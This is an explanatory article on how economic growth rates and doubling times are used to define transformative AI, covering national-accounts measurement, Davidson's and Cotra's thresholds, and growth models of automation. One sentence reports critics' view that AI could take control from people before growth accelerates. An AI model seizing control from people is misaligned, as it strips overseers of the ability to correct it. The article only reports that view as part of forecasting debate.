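# Economic growth thresholds as definitions of transformative AI

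## How output, growth and doubling times are measured

A growth threshold is a rate of economic growth, or a length of time in which output doubles, that forecasters use to mark the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with a very large effect on the world. One such threshold is world output growing 30 per cent a year, which *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) calls "explosive growth". Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker concerned with risks from AI. World output has grown about 3 per cent a year since 1900, so this threshold is about ten times the historical average.

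Defining an AI milestone by economics avoids arguments about what "human-level" or "intelligent" means. Governments already measure output, and their records go back far enough to compare AI with the steam engine. In theory, output should also respond to AI, because if machines could do everything workers do, the supply of workers would no longer limit production. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, cites the economist Robin Hanson for the view that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but sets such AI aside as mostly beyond the chapter's scope. Davidson's own reason for using growth was that a funder wants to know how large AI's effect on society could be and how soon it might come, and a growth forecast bears on both.

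### From spending to real output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. A final good goes to someone who will consume it or keep it, while an intermediate good is used up in making something else. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread to a family for $5. Sales total $8, but GDP rises by $5 because the price of the bread already includes the wheat and the flour. Adding the value that the farmer, miller and baker each contributed ($1, $1 and $3) gives the same answer.

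When a bank pays for access to a language model, it is buying an intermediate service, which counts towards GDP only through what the bank sells. A family's subscription to the same model is a final purchase. A new data centre is also a final purchase, because national accountants treat long-lasting buildings and equipment as investment.

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' output. Davidson also writes it as world population times average income, which shows that it can double through growth in population, average income or both. Output per person is total output divided by population.

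All of these start out as sums of money, which can rise because people produced more or because prices went up. Nominal output is measured at the prices of the day. To get real output, statisticians remove the effect of price changes using a price index called a deflator. Growth thresholds are nearly always about real output. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that most of the source data come in dollars rather than units, so the agency divides spending on each item by a price index for that item. If spending is $14 and the price index is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year, real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50.

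With one good, that settles it. With two goods whose prices move differently there is no single inflation rate, and somebody has to choose how to average. BEA's own illustration has an economy of apples and oranges:

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 1 spending | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price | Year 2 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | $2.00 | 20 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
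| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | $3.00 | 20 | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Total | | | $5.00 | | | $9.00 |

Nominal output rises from $5 to $9, or 80 per cent. To find real growth, one can value both years' fruit at year 1 prices. Year 2's fruit would then have cost 20 × $0.20 + 20 × $0.10 = $6, against $5 in year 1, and growth is 20 per cent. (Economists call this a Laspeyres index.) Or one can value both years at year 2 prices. Year 1's fruit would have cost 10 × $0.25 + 30 × $0.20 = $8.50, against the $9 of year 2, and growth is 5.9 per cent. (This is a Paasche index.)

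Both answers are valid. BEA takes their geometric mean, known as the Fisher index, which is √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, so real growth is 12.7 per cent. Averaging prices the same way gives a rise of 59.7 per cent. Multiplying the two results gives the change in spending, 1.127 × 1.597 = 1.80.

The fruit economy passes a 15 per cent growth threshold at year 1 prices but misses it at year 2 prices, even though both calculations use the same quantities of apples and oranges. The choice of price weights makes much less difference at ordinary growth rates, when prices change slowly. It would matter most in the period that a threshold for transformative AI concerns, when some prices might collapse while others don't.

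To measure growth over several years, BEA multiplies the yearly growth factors together, a method called chain-weighting. It calculates growth from 2014 to 2015 using the prices of those two years, and growth from 2015 to 2016 using the prices of 2015 and 2016. Until 1996 BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. That method overstates growth after the base year because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, and the old prices give those purchases too much weight. In the example, apples became cheap relative to oranges, and the year 1 prices gave the higher growth figure. Chain-weighting corrects this, but the economist Philip Trammell has constructed a case in which machines take over all the work and chain-weighted growth stays slow.

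### Growth rates and doubling times

Some thresholds name a yearly rate and others a doubling time, and a line of algebra turns one into the other. If output grows at a rate g, it is (1 + g) times as large after one year and (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Output that doubles in T years grows at a rate of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, so a doubling time of four years means growth of 18.9 per cent a year.

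| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well at 3 per cent a year but poorly at the much higher rates used to define transformative AI. At 100 per cent a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years, although output actually takes one year to double.

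The last column shows how far apart the proposed thresholds are. After 15 years, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year is more than six times the size of one that started at the same size and grew at 15 per cent. People who write about AI have named rates across this range. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner at 30 per cent and beyond. It also lists Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote of "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop takes to mean 100 per cent a year.

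### How far away the thresholds lie

Official growth figures are far below the proposed thresholds. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts world growth in 2025 at 3.4 per cent. By October the fund had raised that figure to 3.5 per cent and was forecasting 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The highest annual rate since 2018 was 6.7 per cent in 2021, and much of that was recovery from the previous year's pandemic slump.

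The world produced about $118 trillion of goods and services in 2025 at market exchange rates. One year of 30 per cent growth from that level would add about $35 trillion, compared with between $3 trillion and $4 trillion at 2025's growth rate.

US GDP per person has grown steadily over the long run. Wynne and Derr, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, find that it rose about 1.9 per cent a year between 1870 and 2024, a period that includes electrification, the car and the computer. At that rate it doubles roughly every 37 years. A threshold of 15 per cent annual growth in output per person is about eight times this historical trend. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projects that total real output will grow by an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. It estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. Official forecasters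 rarely predict a break from trend, so these projections are weak evidence that none will come.

### What a threshold has to specify

Anyone who sets a growth threshold has to specify which economy it applies to, whether it concerns total output or output per person, the rate, how long growth must last, and whether AI has to be the cause. Three proposals differ on these points. One is Davidson's, and another comes from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. The newest is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms of a wager that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August 2026.

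| | Economy | Total or per person | Rate | Period | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, explosive growth | World | Total | 30% | Yearly rate | No |
| Cotra, transformative AI | World | Total | About 20–30% | Yearly rate | Yes |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | United States | Per person | 15% | One year, above the previous peak | No |

A growth threshold is much harder for the world to cross than for a single country, because new technology does not reach every country at once. If a country with a quarter of world output grew 30 per cent while everyone else grew 3 per cent, world growth would be under 10 per cent. A world figure also depends on how currencies are converted. The IMF's headline rate uses purchasing power parity, meaning exchange rates that equalise what money buys in each country, which gives poorer, faster-growing countries more weight. The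 fund's April figure for 2025 was 3.4 per cent on this basis and 2.9 per cent at market exchange rates. That gap is small against a threshold of 30 per cent, but the choice of rates could matter a good deal if a boom were concentrated in a few rich countries, because their share of world output is larger at market rates.

A growth threshold can refer to total output or to output per person. Growth in total output also includes population growth, but in most rich countries today the two rates differ by about a percentage point or less. The choice therefore matters little for a threshold of 15 or 30 per cent, though it could matter more if AIs were counted as part of the population.

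Open Philanthropy's idea of a tenfold acceleration of world growth implies a threshold of 30 per cent a year, but there is no theoretical reason to choose that exact number, and lower rates would also be outside modern experience. In a model from Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If the model is right, the economy could cross a 15 per cent threshold well before full automation.

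The length of the growth period also matters. A single year at 30 per cent, followed by a return to 3, leaves output about 26 per cent above where it would otherwise have been. That year would be extraordinary, but growth would not have changed lastingly. A doubling-time threshold guards against this because output has to keep growing until it has doubled. Quarterly figures can also mislead, because BEA states its headline quarterly growth as a compound annual rate. A quarter in which output rose 3.6 per cent would appear as growth of 15 per cent.

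An economy can also grow fast because it is recovering from a slump. Macao, a Chinese gambling centre, grew 75.3 per cent in 2023, according to the IMF. That exceeds every threshold in the table, although those apply only to the world or the United States. But Macao's economy had shrunk by more than half in 2020, and in 2023 it was still about a fifth smaller than in 2019. To avoid counting such rebounds, the 2026 bet measures growth from the previous peak. Output per person in some quarter must be at least 15 per cent above the highest level of any quarter a year or more earlier.

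Cotra's wording requires AI to be the cause of the growth, but the bet's does not, despite its title. Without that requirement, anyone can check whether a threshold has been met by looking up the published series, but a boom with another cause would also count. Including it requires an estimate of what output would have been without AI, which no statistical agency publishes. Isolating AI's effect is already difficult at today's modest growth rates. In its October 2026 outlook, the IMF judged that the AI boom was offsetting the damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices, and its 3.1 per cent growth forecast for the year reflects the net effect of both.

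## Open Philanthropy's tenfold acceleration of world growth

Cotra's threshold grew out of an earlier definition that gave no number. In 2016, Open Philanthropy was preparing to make risks from advanced AI a priority, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, wanted a term for the kind of AI he had in mind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Like Davidson after him, Karnofsky chose impact because that is what matters to a funder, and his definition did not depend on whether a machine had human-like consciousness or emotions.

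This left a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer version. AI would count if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition. It would also count if, at about the cost of employing people, it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would count too if they became the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky called even this version far from precise. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant something much bigger than what other people call a "4th industrial revolution". Writers still used "transformative AI" in different ways, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed splitting the term into levels.

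Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI with "biological anchors" set a numerical growth threshold. She estimated that world growth rose tenfold, from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. She put current growth at 2 to 3 per cent a year, so the threshold was 20 to 30 per cent. She called this a very extreme standard, because most economists would consider even 6 per cent implausible this century.

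The analogy holds only if acceleration is measured as a ratio. The industrial revolution added 0.9 percentage points to the growth rate, while Cotra's threshold would add between 18 and 27. The threshold is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the ratio is sensitive to the figure for growth before 1700, which historians have to reconstruct from little evidence. If the true figure were 0.2 per cent, the acceleration would be fivefold and the same reasoning would give a threshold of 10 to 15 per cent.

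### The conditional clause

Cotra attached a condition to the tenfold acceleration: the software has to cause it "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Suppose g₀ is the growth rate without the software, g is the rate that statisticians record after its invention, and g* is the rate the economy would reach if everyone who could profit from the software used it. Cotra's milestone is then

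g* ≥ 10 × g₀.

Cotra's definition doesn't include the recorded growth rate, g. Suppose a company finished training such a system in January and kept it for its own use, or governments barred it from medicine and law while banks spent ten years reorganising around it. If world output grew 3 per cent that year and 3 per cent the next, transformative AI would still have arrived in January by her definition. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she also spoke of systems "capable of" causing the acceleration.

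The clause makes sense because Cotra's method forecasts when developers could afford to build the software, not how quickly hospitals, for example, would buy it. A funder worried about danger also cares when a powerful system exists, which could be well before it has many customers. Karnofsky's longer definition already worked this way, since it covered AI that *could* do most jobs.

The drawback is that g* has to be estimated, by listing the possible uses, deciding which would be profitable, and working out what would happen if people adopted all of them. But if every firm adopted the software at once, chips and electricity would become more expensive and some of the uses would stop being profitable. And if a banned use doesn't count as profitable, a government could make a piece of software stop being transformative by passing a law. AI research is also a profitable use, so a system too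 weak to speed up the economy tenfold might design a successor that could. Cotra's wording doesn't settle whether the earlier system would then qualify.

The clause also leaves open how long users have to build the factories and robots that the software would direct. Cotra wrote that if transformative AI is developed in some year, the world economy would more than double within four years. Growth of 20 per cent a year would produce that doubling, but only if adoption is nearly immediate, which the definition assumes.

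It is therefore much easier to confirm the milestone from growth statistics than to rule it out. AI-driven growth of 25 per cent a year would show that the software exists, but how much one should conclude from growth of 3 per cent depends on how fast one expects adoption to be. A forecaster might think that world growth has an 80 per cent chance of passing 20 per cent within five years once the software exists, and almost no chance without it. After five years of ordinary growth, she should cut her odds that the software existed at the start of that period to a fifth of what they were. A forecaster who expects slow adoption, and puts the same chance at 20 per cent, should cut his odds only to four-fifths of what they were.

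One response is to track many indicators at once. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) listed indicators that included computing power, wages, interest rates, electricity prices and the share of income going to workers, but didn't expect any one of them to provide a sharp boundary. Some of these could move before output does, because investors act on what they expect. A forecaster who wants a date still has to decide which combination of readings would count as the arrival of transformative AI.

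### Is growth a good yardstick?

Defining transformative AI by growth is attractive partly because it leaves open how AI changes the world. In the interview, Cotra said the term was meant to be relatively agnostic about the form AI takes. Output could accelerate because AI runs factories or because it discovers better drugs and materials, and the systems could be built in any way. This neutrality has kept the 2020 definition usable despite large changes in how developers build AI.

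Cotra's definition is neutral only between different ways of producing more, so it doesn't cover every route to transformation that Karnofsky had in mind. An authoritarian government could use AI surveillance to entrench itself for generations while its economy grew 2 per cent a year. That might well be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky's longer definition allows for it. Cotra's would miss it unless the same software could also speed up growth. Some critics go further and argue that AI could take control from people before growth accelerates at all.

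Growth also combines many effects into one figure, using prices as the common unit. Without such a unit, it is hard to say whether cheaper software, a few new medicines and a million driverless lorries amount to a revolution. But anything without a price gets little or no weight. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, cites work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital services and improvements in quality. Total market production is a reasonable proxy for the size of an economic change, but a poor one for whether the change was good. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had noted in their draft that welfare, which includes health, happiness and meaning, is what ultimately matters.

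The long record of economic growth gives a sense of the threshold's scale, but people who disagree about AI draw opposite lessons from it, as Cotra explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (2026). Those who expect slow change point out that electricity, radio, computers and the internet all arrived over the past 150 years without a visible jump in the growth of the leading economies. On this view, new technology keeps growth at 2 per cent, and growth would have slowed without it.

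Those who expect fast change point to the acceleration of growth over thousands of years, from perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC. They explain it by a feedback loop: more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI and robots that could make more AI and robots would create a similar loop, without the twenty years it takes to raise each new worker. The growth models behind Davidson's 30 per cent threshold draw on this longer history. Those who expect slower change reply that the ancient figures are too unreliable to use. Both camps accept that the industrial revolution greatly accelerated growth, so the rate isn't fixed at 2 per cent, but this doesn't show that software could cause another such acceleration.

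A growth threshold is meant to avoid disputes over what counts as intelligence, which are common. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Cotra was among those who disagreed. Definitions based on tasks have a different problem, because the set of tasks that people do keeps changing. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed testing whether AI does 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what workers did in 1800. Karnofsky dealt with this by fixing the list of tasks as of 2016.

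People could not have a similar argument for long about whether the world economy grew 25 per cent last year. But the conditional clause makes the threshold open to dispute again, because asking whether today's software *would* speed growth up tenfold if everyone who could profit from it used it is very close to asking how capable the software is. Without the clause, the threshold is a public fact, but it may come too late for someone worried about powerful AI. The clause puts the milestone at the right time for that person, but people will disagree about whether it has been reached.

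### What Cotra forecast, and what she thinks now

The tenfold figure has surprisingly little to do with the date that Cotra forecast. Her model treats computing power as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain as a guide, and allowed for better algorithms to reduce that amount each year. She then compared it with the computation that a developer could afford. In outline,

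P(affordable by year t) = P(computation needed in t ≤ budget in t × computation per dollar in t).

This calculation does not use a growth rate. Cotra connected it to growth by judging what sort of system would be enough to cause a tenfold acceleration, and she pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. If she had defined transformative AI by a fivefold acceleration but pictured the same system, the model would have produced the same date.

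Her median estimate for that date was about 2050, meaning she thought the software was as likely to become affordable before then as after. In 2016 Karnofsky had said only that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 per cent. When he later summarised Cotra's report for general readers, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he again described the target as a capability, the ability to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took estimates from forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a competition held in 2022, and used them for some of the inputs to Cotra's calculation. The resulting dates were earlier than those the forecasters gave when asked directly. The forecasters may have expected obstacles besides computing power, or just distrusted the model.

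In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, since that would speed up everything that came after. The change made sense for someone worried about sudden progress, but it moved the milestone further from anything measured in the national accounts.

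Her forecasts since then have mostly concerned what AI can do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, she expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. She thought that within another year or two such systems could run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour. If she is right, growth of 20 per cent or more might become physically possible by the mid-2030s.

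During 2026 Cotra repeatedly found that her forecasts had been too cautious. In January she guessed that by December the best model would manage about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that a new model could already manage about half of those that take 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. By August she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026), though it was still far from some of them, such as organising a wedding. She warned against automatically raising her odds of more extreme outcomes, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those. In January she had given a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the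 end of the year.

Cotra's most recent statement is from November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) discusses a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which is that AI has doubled the pace of progress in capabilities relative to the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. She thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Even with those caveats, this is much earlier than a median of 2050.

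World output was on course to grow about 3 per cent in 2026. Cotra's view of AI had shifted greatly, while world growth, the quantity in her original definition, had barely changed. Other forecasters have also turned to measuring AI by its capabilities. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how well-known researchers, including Cotra, have changed their median forecasts for when AI will automate cognitive work.

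### A threshold for productivity instead

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who drew up the 2024 list of indicators, later set a numerical threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital) to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. This definition does not assume that everyone who could profit from AI uses it, so in that respect it is easier to check than Cotra's.

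To compare the two, one has to turn productivity growth into output growth. Economists commonly use

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1 − α) g_L,

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_A of total factor productivity, g_K of capital and g_L of labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. When productivity rises, investment usually follows, and over the long run capital tends to grow as fast as output. Setting g_K equal to g_Y and rearranging gives

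g_Y = g_A / (1 − α) + g_L.

In round numbers, US productivity grows 1 per cent a year, the capital share is one third, and labour grows 0.5 per cent a year. Output then grows 1 ÷ (2/3) + 0.5 = 2 per cent a year, close to the actual rate. Tripling productivity growth raises output growth to about 5 per cent, and multiplying it by five raises it to about 8 per cent. These rates would be very high by modern standards, cutting the doubling time of output from 35 years to 14 or 9, but they are still far below 20 per cent. To reach Cotra's range with the same capital share, productivity would have to grow at roughly 12 to 17 times its historical rate.

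Output can also grow fast while productivity grows slowly. Suppose AI and robots do nearly all the work, so that 95 per cent of income goes to the owners of machines. If productivity growth stays at 1 per cent, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.05 + 0.5 = 20.5 per cent, which compounds to about 23 per cent over a year. Output grows this fast because machines are building more machines, even though each machine is only slightly better than the last.

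| | Productivity growth | Capital's share of income | Output growth | 3 to 5 times normal productivity growth? | Cotra's 20–30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 1/3 | 2% | No | No |
| Productivity growth triples | 3% | 1/3 | 5% | Yes, at the low end | No |
| Productivity growth rises fivefold | 5% | 1/3 | 8% | Yes | No |
| Machines do nearly all the work | 1% | 95% | 23% | No | Yes |

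The table applies both definitions to one economy, assuming that AI caused the change and that everyone who could profit from AI already uses it. The last row also shows the rate at which growth would settle after a transition. Reaching that rate could take decades unless investors recovered their costs quickly enough to keep expanding the stock of machines by at least 20% a year.

The productivity threshold therefore suits someone who wants to know whether AI is helping the economy produce more from the same inputs. It is much less suited to detecting an economy that grows by copying its workforce, even though the economists' explanation of how AI might raise productivity includes making cognitive labour far more abundant. Whether that abundance would appear as productivity depends on how statisticians measure capital. RAND, a US research organisation, splits growth in output per hour into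 better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity, which is the remainder. If statisticians count a new data centre as capital and measure its services well, much of the work its AI does will appear as capital's contribution. If they undercount those services, the same work will fall into the remainder and look like a rise in productivity.

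## Davidson's 30 per cent line and the growth models behind it

Davidson wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) partly to check Cotra's forecast. If economists had strong reasons to expect world output to grow about 3 per cent a year until 2100, AI that made it grow ten times faster could not arrive this century, and her dates had to be wrong. He looked for such reasons in growth records, a survey of economists and a long list of growth models, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

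Davidson's 30 per cent threshold applies to total world output, but he gave his own odds for a stricter version, in which output per person grows that fast for more than ten years. After ten years at 30 per cent, output per person would be almost 14 times as high.

Davidson's figure of 30 per cent is the next step in a series of tenfold increases. On his numbers, world growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and a little more than 150 years to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He uses this history to answer the most natural objection, that even China at its fastest never sustained more than 10 per cent. Someone in 1750, when growth had never passed 0.3 per cent, could have ruled out 3 per cent in the same way. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls 30 per cent impossible, but it gives no reason to expect 30 per cent rather than, say, 8.

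### Growth over ten thousand years

The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into eras of roughly steady growth. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. Another jump in that range would bring a doubling time of between three weeks and three months, and an economy that doubles every three months grows 1,500 per cent a year. If these two jumps are any guide, growth after a third would be far above 30 per cent a year, though two are very few to extrapolate from.

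Davidson's colleague David Roodman instead fitted one smooth curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, the economy grows faster as it gets larger. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065. The fitted curve reaches infinite output in 2047.

The infinity follows from simple arithmetic. Davidson calculates that each time world output has doubled, its growth rate has risen by about 40 per cent on average. Each doubling then takes 1/1.4 times as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 3 per cent a year, the doublings take

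23.4 + 16.7 + 12.0 + 8.5 + … years.

These terms shrink so quickly that the infinite series adds up to about 82 years. After seven doublings, 74 years from the start, output doubles every 2.2 years, which is faster than 30 per cent a year. Under the equation, infinitely many more doublings follow in the last eight years.

No economy can produce infinite output from a finite supply of energy and materials, so the equation must stop being true before that date. The equation leaves out physical limits, so it can't show when they would start to matter, which could be before growth reaches 30 per cent or long after. Davidson argues that scientific theories often work only within limits, so a prediction of infinity doesn't discredit the earlier part of the curve. He also points to models in which growth keeps rising but output always stays finite.

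The weak data are a more serious problem. Nobody measured world output before modern times, and Davidson thinks growth might have been flat from 5000 BC to about 1600. Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's reviewers, prefers an account in which growth rose once, slowly, between 1500 and 1900. Roodman tested his model by pushing all the figures to the edges of their likely ranges, and the median date moved by less than five years. But this mostly reflects that growth used to be much lower than it is now, which is also true in Garfinkel's account, so it doesn't show that growth accelerated smoothly.

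The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for smooth acceleration. He compared five regions that were cut off from each other about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by starting population, as one would expect if more people have more ideas. The chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120, although the larger regions surely differed from the smaller ones in other ways.

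Recent growth doesn't fit Roodman's curve well. His model gives a median growth rate of 7 per cent for 2020, about twice the rate of the preceding two decades. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate and applies randomly chosen changes from the historical record. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and a 15 per cent chance that it never happens.

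### Why workers limit growth

Davidson's explanation for the missing acceleration is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. To see why this matters, start with the equation from which economists derive the growth formula in the previous section:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

As before, Y is output, K capital, L labour and α capital's share of income, which is about 0.4 in Davidson's figures. A is total factor productivity, which represents the level of technology in these models. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32 per cent, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. Davidson illustrates this with laptops, which make workers more productive until everyone has enough and extra ones go unused.

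People invest a share s of output in new capital, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

change in K = sY − δK.

With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, each new machine adds less output than the last, but it still wears out. Eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines and growth stops. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from new ideas, which raise A.

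Ideas differ from machines because everyone can use the same one at once. If a country doubles its factories and workers, it doesn't need to discover its technology again, and if the technology also improves, output more than doubles. But ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the growth of A as proportional to

I^λ ÷ A^φ,

where I is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. Over the long run, A then grows λ/φ times as fast as research effort. They take a value of about 0.32 for the United States from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent.

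Before about 1880, extra output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and so more output. Then birth rates in developed countries fell even as incomes rose. Extra output could still be invested in machines, but it no longer led to more workers and researchers, and the feedback loop broke. Growth then settled at a roughly constant rate, as the number of researchers grew and ideas got harder to find. Sharply diminishing returns to research could also have ended the acceleration, but Davidson thinks this less likely. In the models he studied, growth would have kept accelerating despite those returns if population had still responded to output.

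### When machines can do the work

Now suppose that machines can do every job as well and as cheaply as people. Labour becomes something that firms can build, so L joins K and the equation becomes

Y = A × K.

Doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many there already are. The stock of machines grows at a rate of sA − δ, and it can keep growing at that rate because extra machines no longer need extra workers.

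Suppose a machine produces output each year worth half of what it cost, and its owners reinvest a fifth of that output. If we ignore wear, the stock of machines grows 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent a year, and without new ideas it would keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

If a fixed share of the machines do research, a second feedback begins. Each doubling of the machines also doubles research effort, which raises output per machine by 25 per cent, so the same reinvested share buys more machines:

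| Machines (start = 1) | Output per machine (start = 1) | Growth of machine stock per year | Years to double again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 15.6% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 19.5% | 3.9 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 24.3% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 3.03 | 30.3% | 2.6 |

After 25 years, the number of machines is growing by 30 per cent a year and the economy is 97 times its original size. The table is based on the assumptions that research produces results immediately and that nothing else runs short, both of which make growth faster.

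Land, energy or minerals could run short. To allow for this, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where β is below 1 if doubling the machines no longer doubles output. Growth still accelerates as long as

λ/φ + β > 1.

With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to be above 0.68 for explosive growth. If β is 0.6, doubling the machines and the research effort multiplies output by 2^0.92, or 1.89. Output per machine falls by about 5 per cent with each doubling, so growth slows. Explosive growth is therefore possible with limited resources, but only if they don't constrain output too much.

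Davidson also considers an economy in which people and machines still share the work. In one such model, growth accelerates without limit only if capital's share of income rises above 75 per cent in both production and research, compared with about 40 per cent when he wrote. He treats such a rise as one possible early sign of explosive growth, and its absence made him doubt that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

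### A task that machines cannot do

The main threat to this result is the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly take a rising share of spending and hold down overall growth. Davidson illustrates it with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Farming once dominated output, but as machines made food cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and faster progress on farms no longer did much to raise overall growth.

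One can write total output as

Y = [(1 − b) × M^ρ + b × H^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where M is the output of automated tasks, H is the output of tasks that only people do, and b is the share of spending on human tasks at the start. The number ρ shows how easily one kind of output can stand in for the other. When it is below zero, people need some of both, and the further below zero it is, the tighter the bottleneck.

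Suppose that human tasks begin with only 10 per cent of spending and never improve, while automated output grows 30 per cent a year for ever. With ρ at −1, the economy develops like this:

| Year | Automated output (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Growth in that year | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 21% | 29% |
| 10 | 14 | 6.1 | 12% | 61% |
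| 15 | 51 | 8.5 | 4% | 85% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 1% | 95% |

Total growth is roughly 30 per cent multiplied by the share of spending that still goes to automated tasks. By year 10 that share is about 40 per cent, so total growth is about 12 per cent. Total output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however productive the machines become.

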